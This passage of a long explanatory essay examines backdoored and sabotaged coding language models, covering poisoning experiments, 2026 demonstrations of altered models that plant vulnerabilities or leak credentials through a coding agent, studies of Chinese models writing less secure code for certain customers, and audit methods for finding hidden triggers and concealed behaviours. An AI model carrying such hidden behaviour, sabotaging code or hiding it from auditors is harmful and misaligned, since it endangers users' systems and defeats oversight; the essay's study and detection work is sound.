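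The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in other tests, including the switch from English to German. In another test, the team fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on poisoned data so that they would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success rate.

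None of these behaviours was writing vulnerable code. Gibberish is convenient for experiments because researchers can measure it in a model that has had no fine-tuning, but producing it is simpler than writing a useful vulnerability, which requires a working program with a particular flaw. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples. They did not put the models they poisoned during pretraining through realistic safety training, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

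Cotroneo and colleagues (2024), whom Souly and colleagues cite, poisoned the fine-tuning data of AI code generators. Mada mentions an unnamed 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 were enough to plant a backdoor in a code model. If that is typical, vulnerable code may not need many more examples than gibberish does, but nobody has shown this for pretraining at the scale of current models. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 58 times as many as the largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

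The result matters most for outsiders who poison data, since almost anyone can publish 250 web pages. It makes little difference to a dishonest developer, who can add as many examples to the training data as needed.

### The demonstrations of 2026

In 2026, security researchers showed how cheaply someone can alter a finished model. Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, made a model write vulnerable code. Digital Trends took the story from The Register, another news site. Dir.bg's Bulgarian news report, *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, quotes her social-media post about the backdoor. Mada published his experiment on the website of his company, AISLE.

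ProjectDiscovery, another security company, published a research article on its backdoored model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports the outcome, and slabb gives the cost in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. *BadEngram* (2026) is a research paper from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe.

| Demonstration | What the altered model did | Cost and scale |
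|---|---|---|
| Paxton-Fear, in Digital Trends | Wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on another person's machine | Under $100 and about an hour, with ten poisoned examples |
| AISLE, by Mada | Added a harmless marker line to every edit of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), and to nothing else | About $30 of computing, with five models |
| ProjectDiscovery, in Help Net Security and slabb | Handed over a project's credentials, such as passwords and keys, through a coding agent | Under $50, with one model of 7 billion parameters |
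| *BadEngram* | Showed the planted behaviour on 96.6% of triggered inputs and 0.1% of similar inputs without the trigger | About 0.02% of the parameters changed, according to Help Net Security |

Paxton-Fear's ten examples aren't comparable to the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments, because ten examples can have a large effect in a short round of fine-tuning, where the model may have little else to learn from. BadSeek, an earlier altered model, took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor to make, according to *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*.

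The press reports also leave some doubt about what Paxton-Fear's model did. Digital Trends says the model "reliably" produced vulnerable code but gives no success rate and mentions no trigger. Paxton-Fear called it a real backdoor. If the model wrote the vulnerability in response to many kinds of requests, an ordinary security test would soon find it.

Mada altered two models from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, then asked each to repair security flaws in 941 tasks. The altered models made the correct repair every time, but they also added the marker line in all 613 kernel tasks and in none of the other 328. The original models never added the line. Most kernel tasks involved files absent from the training examples, so the altered models had not simply memorised file names.

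A result of zero in 328 gives a saboteur only limited reassurance, because the true rate could still be nearly 1%. The marker line was also identical each time and had nothing to do with the repair, so a careful reviewer could spot it. Mada says a saboteur could train a model to insert complex vulnerabilities instead. He didn't test this, and his company sells protection against such models, but "Sleeper Agents" had already shown that a backdoor can produce flawed code and not just a fixed line.

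ProjectDiscovery's model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool for letting a model work on a programmer's files, and gave away the credentials when it met the trigger. Static analysis of the finished software would not catch this, because the model can do this harm without leaving a flaw in the code. The added training involved about 43 million parameters, or 0.6% of the model, according to slabb.

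BadEngram exploits a newer kind of model with a memory component alongside its ordinary weights. The component looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table of learned values and passes some of the results into the model's internal activity. Pillar Security and Fujitsu altered only this memory. When they restored the clean values, the attack success rate fell from 96.6% to at most 0.32%, which is good evidence that the backdoor worked through the table. An auditor who compared only the ordinary weights with those of the original model would find no difference. These figures come from a controlled model, but a separate test confined a backdoor to the memory of a released model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

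In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft altered models without training them, by directly rewriting fewer than ten neurons, the small units of calculation inside a model. An agent with 8 billion parameters then issued a command of their choosing in at least 98.8% of tests where the trigger was present. Their initial results for a model with 27 billion parameters were lower, at 51% and 83.7%, depending on how many examples they used to adjust the edit. An automated detector caught most of the edited copies. The method makes the model output a short, fixed piece of text, which suits a command. It is probably less useful for planting a vulnerability, which has to fit the code around it.

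None of these attacks requires a malicious program in the model's files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes between behaviour the model has learned and such programs, which run when somebody loads the model and which malware scanners can look for.

### What altered copies imply about an original developer

Some critics think the 2026 demonstrations are less important because they all used altered copies of models. The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that a hostile copy is a new file with a new hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. People who use the developer's original release and check its hash are unaffected. Checking the hash is a good defense against hostile republished copies, but it doesn't protect against sabotage of the original release.

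The same post argues that "Sleeper Agents" counts against closed models, since the adversary in that experiment is whoever trained the model. But the same risk applies to open-weight models, which are also usually trained in private. Publishing the weights gives outsiders more to examine, but whoever trained the model still had the opportunity to plant hidden behavior.

The demonstrations show that a model can carry a backdoor and still do its ordinary work well. A developer has far more money, data and control than any of these researchers, and could presumably train such a model at least as well. But this is not evidence that any developer has done so or would want to.

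A developer would also have to keep the backdoor hidden across millions of users if the model became popular, while the researchers' models only had to behave normally in a few hundred or a few thousand tests. At BadEngram's rate of 0.1%, a backdoor would go off by mistake about 1,000 times per million requests. The rate in normal use might be much lower, because the test inputs deliberately resembled triggered ones. Still, a developer would need a more precise backdoor than these experiments have shown, or a planted flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake when it appears by accident.

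The saboteur could also be an employee. Zeng and colleagues warn about insiders who can change a model's weights before release. The company might then have an earlier, clean copy and could find the change by comparing that copy with the released model. An outside auditor would have only the altered version, published by the real developer under its usual name.

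## Has sabotage been found in a released coding model?

No published study has shown that a developer deliberately sabotaged a released coding model. Two security companies and a defence contractor have reported that Chinese models write less secure code for certain customers, a pattern that a backdoor aimed at those customers could produce. The statistical evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest, and an unintended effect of training could explain the pattern at least as well as sabotage.

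### Flaws that nobody planted

Coding models learn from public code, much of which is insecure, so they often write vulnerable code even when no one has sabotaged them. In *From Model to Breach*, Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) gave 15 open-weight models 17 unfinished Python programs, each inviting a particular kind of flaw. They generated 25 completions of each program and checked them with static analysis. They then rewrote each task as an English instruction in 11 different wordings and retested seven of the models.

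| Model | Vulnerable, completing a program | Vulnerable, following English instructions |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B Instruct (Google) | 10.4% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct (Alibaba) | 11.5% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B Instruct (DeepSeek) | 16.6% | 18% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B Instruct (Alibaba) | 18.2% | 27% |
| CodeLlama 70B Instruct (Meta) | 37.4% | 32% |

Qwen3-Coder's rate rose by almost 9 percentage points even though the prompts named no customer. The two formats differ by much more than a phrase, but the result shows how much the security of a model's code can change for reasons unrelated to politics.

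The country a model comes from is also a poor guide to how secure its code is. Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, tests models on tasks where code can be written safely or unsafely, without asking for safe code. In its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last of 11 models, with 50% of its answers secure, but two other Chinese models, Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5, beat several Western ones. By October, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, the average for 18 models was 62%, and the best two, both American, reached 73%. Because rates vary this much between models, an auditor looking for sabotage has to check whether a model's rate changes with the customer.

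### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

The American security company CrowdStrike studied this question in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security. The researchers added phrases to the model's general instructions saying who the code was for, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". They tested 121 configurations of these phrases, including one with no added phrase, and sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

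With no trigger words in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. That rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is a relative increase of about 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

CrowdStrike also asked for a web application for a Uyghur community. The model repeatedly produced sites with severe flaws, including one where anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. Sites for a football fan club had flaws too, but CrowdStrike judged them much less severe. The post gives no comparable counts for the two kinds of site, so this example adds little to the main result.

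### How strong is the evidence?

Each configuration had 50 tasks and five answers to each, or 250 answers. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the Tibet figure would run from about 22% to 33%. The baseline is uncertain too. If it also rests on 250 answers, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.272 × 0.728 / 250 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 250) ≈ 0.0375

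Dividing the difference of 0.082 by this gives z ≈ 2.2. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

That would be reasonable evidence if CrowdStrike had planned only one comparison, but there were 120 other configurations to compare with the baseline, and chance alone would produce three or four differences this large. A standard correction for 120 comparisons requires a z of about 3.5, and z would be only about 3 even if CrowdStrike had measured the baseline perfectly. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that the report might be "cherry-picking particularly egregious results", since it gives a rate for this one very specific scenario but not for the others.

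This may also be the wrong baseline. The Washington Post reported CrowdStrike's early results in September 2025, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* reproduces part of its article. Requests involving industrial control systems were the riskiest type, with flaws in 22.8% of answers even without any mention of a group or region. If that figure comes from the same data, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points, and the z-score falls to about 1.1.

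Pooling the politically sensitive prompts could provide much better evidence. CrowdStrike lists 13 phrases for named organisations, 12 general settings and nine political or regional options, with "none" counted as one of the settings and one of the options. These produce exactly the reported total of 121 configurations if CrowdStrike combined every general setting with every political option and used each named organisation on its own (12 × 9 + 13 = 121). In that case, "based in Tibet" appeared in 12 configurations and 3,000 requests. Comparing these with the 3,000 requests that had the same settings but no political phrase could reliably detect a rise of about 3 points.

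CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. This claim may rest on a pooled comparison, and if so it matters more than the Tibet example. But in its post, CrowdStrike does not report the pooled rates, name the statistical test or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

Refusals make the vulnerability rates harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests made for Falun Gong, which would leave about 1,650 answers out of 3,000. CrowdStrike probably excluded refusals from its rates. In the early results, the model refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State, yet 42.1% of its responses for that group's industrial control systems were unsafe. If refusals were as common for those systems and CrowdStrike had counted them as safe, the unsafe share could not have exceeded 39%.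 Excluding refusals is reasonable but can distort the comparison. If the model refused mostly easy tasks, the remaining ones would be harder, and the vulnerable share would rise even if the model's code for each of them was unchanged. Comparing only tasks that the model answered under both conditions would reduce this problem.

Because tasks were repeated, the 250 answers also contain less information than answers to 250 different tasks would. In the extreme case, where all five answers to each prompt were equally secure, there would be only 50 independent results, and the interval for Tibet would widen to roughly 15% to 40%. But every configuration used the same 50 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would remove differences in difficulty and might strengthen CrowdStrike's case. The post does not include the results needed for that comparison.

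The scoring may have added some error. One person checked 85 answers and found that the language model used for scoring identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Errors that were equally common in every configuration would not create a false effect, but words such as "Uyghur" in the generated program could have influenced the scoring model and created one. 85 answers are too few to rule this out.

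### Attempts to repeat the result

A small group of researchers tried to reproduce the effect and failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes how they tested two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers to each. They used a language model to score the answers and found no noticeable difference. They also tried yes-or-no questions about particular flaws, and then 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that uses static analysis, but still found no noticeable difference.

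This counts against a large effect but is not strong evidence against the effect CrowdStrike reported. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test with 100 answers per condition would detect the difference only about 28% of the time, and a test with 282 would detect it about 64% of the time. In the first test, the scoring model also rated 85% of the answers as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise that rate. gersonkroiz acknowledges that the group had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

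The consulting firm and defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran a wider test in May 2026. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6, an American one. When the prompt said the code was for the US government, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%, MiniMax M2.5's by 20% and DeepSeek V4-Pro's by 5%. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

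The evidence for the 130% figure is weak. It comes from a test in which each model built one kind of program, an internal administration console, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). In the technical appendix, Booz Allen reports 3,389 runs, but it could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. It repeated key tests up to 15 times and gives no confidence intervals. In some tests, the prompt for the American contractor also included several sentences about security standards that the neutral prompt lacked, so the customer was not the only difference. The appendix is also inconsistent about refusals. Booz Allen writes that the Chinese models refused the China-related version of a task "in all cases", but reports an average refusal rate of 8% for DeepSeek on such tasks.

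Booz Allen's study is only a partial replication, since it tested a later DeepSeek model and found almost no change in it. The two studies' results for Americans also differ. American customers got the most secure code in CrowdStrike's early results, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. Both results could be right, since the models are different and come from different companies, but together they don't show a consistent policy of giving Americans worse code.

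### Hirundo's study of Qwen3-Coder

In October 2026 Hirundo, a company that alters models to remove unwanted behaviour, published a more carefully controlled experiment in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026). The company had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, where users sign up and store a private secret, and changed only the phrase naming the customer. The model built 190 applications each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese one and a Hong Kong democracy group. It built another 380 under two neutral prompts, one that named nobody and one for a football fan club.

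Hirundo then attacked the running applications with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. This is a better measure than a language model's opinion because it counts a flaw only if an attack works. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the applications for the American contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one, according to *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), a Russian news report. Hirundo's headline figure of 19% is again the relative difference between the two rates.

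With 190 applications in each group, the difference of 11 points has a 95% interval of about 1 to 21 points, and z is about 2.3. This is almost as weak as the Tibet result, although Hirundo had far fewer comparisons to choose from. Its other two headline results are that applications for the Hong Kong group were 28% more likely to leak users' secrets, and that attacks were 27% more likely to succeed against the American contractor's applications than against a neutral customer's when the prompt also included a request for secure code. The last comparison had only 70 applications for the American contractor. The three results use two measures of security and at least two kinds of comparison, so it is hard to know how many other differences Hirundo could have reported.

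Hirundo also sells a product meant to fix the vulnerability. It made an altered copy of the model by removing what it calls "CCP alignment", a tendency to follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. All three gaps disappeared in this copy. Luria presents this as proof that the vulnerability was in the weights and that Hirundo's product fixes it.

The claim about the weights is true but not very informative. If the same software runs the same model with the same settings, a consistent response to a customer's name has to come from the weights, whether or not somebody planted it. CrowdStrike had also run the published weights directly, so Hirundo may not have been the first to show this.

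The repair is more interesting because it suggests a link between political training and insecure code. But a gap that is partly due to chance will often shrink when it is measured again. Even if the gap between the two contractors fell from 11 points to zero, the change would have a z of only about 1.6 with samples of this size. Altering a model can also affect its code for reasons unrelated to politics, and Hirundo compared only the original model and its altered copy. Another copy, altered to a similar degree on an unrelated subject, would have shown whether removing the political material made the difference.

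Luria describes the earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors" and compares the behaviour to a sleeper agent. Booz Allen, however, says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code.

### Sabotage, side effect or chance

CrowdStrike favours the explanation that the insecure code is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained its model to respond negatively to certain subjects. The model could then have associated words such as "Falun Gong" with bad things in general, and written insecure code when they appeared in a coding request. CrowdStrike suggests that this might be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of behaviour changes how it behaves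 on other subjects. In the best-known experiments, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. CrowdStrike's explanation involves roughly the reverse, with training on political answers leading to insecure code, which is plausible but unproven.

There is good evidence for the political training itself. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 would sometimes write a detailed plan for a Falun Gong request in its visible reasoning and then refuse to answer. CrowdStrike ran the weights without any outside filter, so the model must have learned to refuse. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern in the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3, and linked both to alignment with the Chinese government. It tested this link by strengthening and weakening each pattern while the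 model answered 30 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. Nobody seems to have weakened the pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and then measured the security of the model's code, which would test CrowdStrike's explanation more directly than Hirundo's repair did.

The Islamic State result also fits a general association with bad things. Requests for that group had the highest reported rate of unsafe code, and Western models refuse to help it as well. A side effect could also explain why DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, showed similar and often stronger biases. A general association might pass to the smaller model through those answers, but a narrow backdoor probably would not unless they included the trigger. But DeepSeek made both models, so it could have planted the same behaviour in each.

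The training data might have caused the effect even without any political training. The Post's article suggested that code from projects in Tibet or Xinjiang could be of lower quality, or that someone had tampered with it. The model might then imitate the code it had seen alongside those names. Irrelevant information may also distract a model. One Slashdot commenter thought that mentioning a Monty Python film crew might do as much harm as mentioning Falun Gong, because the model would waste effort working out why it mattered. CrowdStrike's results for non-political phrases could help test this if it published all of them. A stronger test would give American models the names of groups that are unpopular in the United States.

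Deliberate sabotage remains possible, since a saboteur who cared most about deniability might want a small effect. But an 8-point rise would be an odd design, because most of the code for a Tibetan customer would be no worse than usual and anybody could find the extra flaws. The laboratory-made backdoors described earlier also worked far more reliably.

DeepSeek had not answered the Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware covered the story in September 2025. None of the four Chinese developers in Booz Allen's study, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, responded to Fox News's requests for comment.

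### What official evaluations have tested

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), seems well placed to investigate. NIST says CAISI's duties include assessing foreign systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but most of CAISI's published findings are about other topics.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the main findings, which cover ability, cost, adoption, political narratives and resistance to attack. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Under a common jailbreaking technique, that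 model also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These weaknesses to attack and misuse are serious, but none of the listed findings concerns whether the model writes worse code for particular customers.

CAISI's later work has included the general abilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro, political censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, and Kimi K3's ability to attack software. Its report on GLM-5.2 found that the model might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI may have looked for planted flaws without publishing the results, but its public findings don't show whether any of these models were sabotaged.

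The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, also tests models. In July 2025 it rated the safety and security of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. Nine were "medium risk", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The newsletter adds that the institute anonymises most of the results it reports, so a foreign user can learn little from them about a particular model.

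### What would show intent

A larger experiment could settle whether the effect exists. Researchers would need about 410 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% in one planned comparison, or about 1,000 in each group if they corrected for 120 comparisons. They could choose the comparisons in advance, use many more tasks and publish every answer. This would be fairly cheap with an open-weight model. But a clear result would still not explain how the model came to behave that way.

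Some flaws would be much harder to explain as accidents. For example, a model might repeatedly insert the same secret value into encryption software it writes for one customer, creating a flaw that only someone who already knew the value could exploit. A general bias against the customer might make the code careless, but it would be unlikely to produce the same secret value each time. Evidence that attackers had used the value before its public discovery would further strengthen the case for sabotage, although they might have found it by studying the model.

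A precise trigger would be less conclusive, because it could be a natural backdoor that nobody planted. Even if someone did plant it, an outsider or an employee could have done so without the company's knowledge.

The most direct evidence of sabotage would come from the developer's own files. Investigators might find training examples that paired a customer's name with deliberately flawed code, along with the program that generated them or messages explaining their purpose. Records of who added the examples would be just as important.

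## What can testing a model's behaviour show?

Companies that download a model rarely see its developer's files, but they can test its behaviour as much as they like. A test can expose sabotage if it happens to trigger a planted behaviour. It is much harder to show that a model is clean, even if it passes every test.

### What passed tests prove

Suppose a company gives a coding agent 1,000 tasks, and the agent never leaks a password. If each task independently has a chance p of causing a leak, the chance of no leaks in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the company can rule out any p that puts this chance below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so the leak rate is probably below 0.3%. Over a million tasks, the agent could still leak passwords up to about 3,000 times.

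Medical researchers apply this "rule of three" to side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. This matters for code too, because the limit doubles to 6/n if static analysis catches only half of the planted vulnerabilities. If it catches none, passing the tests is no evidence that the model doesn't plant them. The rule also requires zero failures, which is realistic for leaked passwords but not for vulnerabilities in general, since ordinary coding models produce those all the time.

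The limit applies only to the kind of input that the company tested. Suppose a model sabotages every request that mentions a particular bank, and one request in 100,000 mentions it. A random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including one of them. The company would need about 300,000 requests to raise that chance to 95%. If its sample came from a source that never mentions the bank, it would not find the sabotage however many requests it tested.

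Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small tests to predict the risk of harmful answers across many more questions. They estimated the probability that each test question would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They then fitted a trend to the ten questions with the highest probabilities and extended it to the larger number. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method could help with rare accidents or a backdoor that sometimes goes off by mistake. But it assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same source, so it would probably miss a precise trigger that appears only in real use.

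Engineers typically want systems that could cause severe harm to have a failure probability of around one in a billion, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which critiques Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme. By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure probability that low would take 3 billion tests without a failure.

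### The search for a trigger

Testing every possible trigger is also impractical for all but the shortest triggers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000³, or about 2.1 × 10¹⁵, sequences of three tokens, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 66 years. Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless backdoor from pretraining, switches from English to French after a trigger of nine Latin tokens, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). A vocabulary of the same size allows about 9 × 10⁴⁵ sequences of that length.

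Some triggers also work in approximate form, which makes them easier for auditors to find. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to print a fixed hostile sentence after a five-token trigger, then tried random selections of those tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. At one token per second, an auditor could test 128,000 single tokens in about a day and a half. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B also responded often, especially to three or more of the tokens, but one based on Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear relationship between susceptibility and model size.

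Partial triggers can also be much weaker than complete ones. In a sentiment-classification test, *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found that the trigger "tell me seriously" worked 99.23% of the time and "seriously" alone 20.94%. At that rate, an auditor who tried the single word ten times would have about a 90% chance of seeing the planted behaviour. But if a coding model often writes vulnerable code anyway, the auditor could easily mistake a vulnerability caused by a partial trigger for an ordinary error. A saboteur can also train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, as the low rate of accidental activation in BadEngram suggests.

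When the trigger is a topic, the auditor doesn't need the exact words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one model that brings up whales in response to any prompt about classical music, and another that writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the topic. Someone who sabotages a coding model probably has a target in mind, so an auditor could start with a list of banks, government agencies, defence contractors and well-known software projects.

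For example, an auditor could request ten database queries for each of 10,000 names, or 100,000 in total. If the model normally writes an unsafe query 10% of the time, the chance of eight or more unsafe queries for a particular name is less than one in a million, so a backdoor that worked every time would stand out. If the trigger only raised the rate from 10% to 20%, the auditor would need roughly 300 queries per name, or 3 million in total, to have a good chance of finding it without many false alarms. That is still far fewer than the number of three-token sequences, but the test only works if the target is on the list.

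### Changing one detail at a time

Paired testing makes these comparisons more sensitive. An auditor gives the model the same coding task twice, changing only one detail, such as the customer's name, and uses static analysis to compare the resulting programs. CrowdStrike used this kind of test to get its disputed results for DeepSeek-R1.

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 different tasks with and without the name of a bank and gets these results:

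| | Safe with the bank's name | Unsafe with the bank's name |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe without it** | 870 | 30 |
| **Unsafe without it** | 10 | 90 |

The unsafe rate is 10% without the name and 12% with it. If the auditor treated these as two unrelated groups of 1,000, the difference would have a z of only about 1.4, which could easily be chance. But the 960 tasks with the same result both times say nothing about the effect of the name. Among the other 40, 30 were unsafe only with the name and 10 only without it, so

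z = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2

A difference this large would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The advantage depends on the model being fairly consistent on each task. If its answers varied a lot between attempts, many more tasks would change result by chance and z would be smaller.

*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) used a similar design to test whether security advice helps. The researchers gave eight models pairs of prompts that asked for the same function with and without the advice, and collected five answers to each. Experts made the final decision on whether each program was vulnerable, with help from static analysis and GPT-5. An auditor looking for sabotage could replace the advice with a customer's name.

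The experts matter because static analysis misses some vulnerabilities. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) warns that flaws that come from a program's logic or its particular use may need other kinds of analysis. For example, a web page that lets anyone act as an administrator may contain no suspicious line of code, only a missing check. Auditors can measure how much their tools miss by running them on programs whose security is already known. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a set of 1,080 programs for this purpose, covering 108 tasks. A comparison between two versions of a task can still be fair if the tool makes the same mistakes on both, but it won't reveal a planted flaw that the tool never detects.

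Paired testing works best for sabotage aimed at a customer, country or subject that an auditor can guess. It would miss an arbitrary phrase that the auditor never tries. It would probably also miss a backdoor that needs two details at once, because each detail would do nothing alone and a list of 1,000 details contains 499,500 possible pairs. Nor can it detect a general rise in flaws or the effects of secure examples missing from the training data, because these would affect both versions of the task equally.

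### Feeding a model its own answers

An auditor who can't guess the trigger might get the model to produce it. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method called self-feeding. They sent a model an ordinary message, such as "Tell me a joke", then sent its answer back as the next message, and repeated this up to ten times. They hoped the text would drift towards the material used in fine-tuning.

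Researchers planted backdoors in six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and tested whether self-feeding, which means feeding a model's answers back to it, would set them off. They started from the same number of ordinary messages, 20, with each model. Self-feeding set off a backdoor in five of the six models and in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and starting message (19.2%). Sending the same message ten times without feeding back the answer set off a backdoor in only one combination. That message was about lost credentials, which was close to one of the planted triggers, "show my login credentials".

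On the original, clean models, self-feeding raised two false alarms, both on Llama 3.2. In one, the model had mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. With 23 correct alarms, the pooled precision was 23/25, or 92%. This figure depends on half of the tested models being sabotaged. The method flagged five of the six sabotaged models and one of the six clean ones. If those rates held for a collection in which 1% of models were sabotaged, only about 5% of the flagged models would be sabotaged.

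Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still detected all five backdoors, but Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off from the same results. Even with no false alarms, six clean models are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

The bigger problem is that 80% of the fine-tuning examples contained backdoors. Hasan and Hossain think that feeding the model its own answer in place of a user's message encourages it to write what a user would say next. Most of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers, so it often wrote a trigger and then responded to it. In one conversation about coffee, the model asked for a payment service's secret key, and the backdoor activated at the next step. Hasan and Hossain say that realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the data, but they did not test whether self-feeding works at those levels.

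A related test suggests that it may not. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) let a model with a Harry Potter backdoor generate 512 texts freely. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Self-feeding also requires a way to recognise the malicious output. Hasan and Hossain's models printed explicit labels for the attacks, so a program could find them by searching for keywords. If a model instead wrote an unsafe database query, an auditor could find the flaw but would have trouble telling whether it was sabotage, because unsabotaged models also write vulnerable code.

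### Using one model to question another

In an automated audit, a language model questions the suspect model, forms a theory about what is wrong, and asks more questions to test it. Automated audits developed from exercises with human auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents and tested them on the same model. In another 2025 exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

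Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

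With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its audits. The most effective added tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text without the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. A user of an open-weight model can run the same test because they control its exact input.

The results behind these averages varied widely. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but in one group of models it found opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16. With the tool for continuing text, it found that opposition in 15 of 16. Repeating the same audit would therefore help much more with some behaviours than with others. The results also depended on how the researchers trained the models. On models trained on example conversations and then given the more effective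 training against admissions, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

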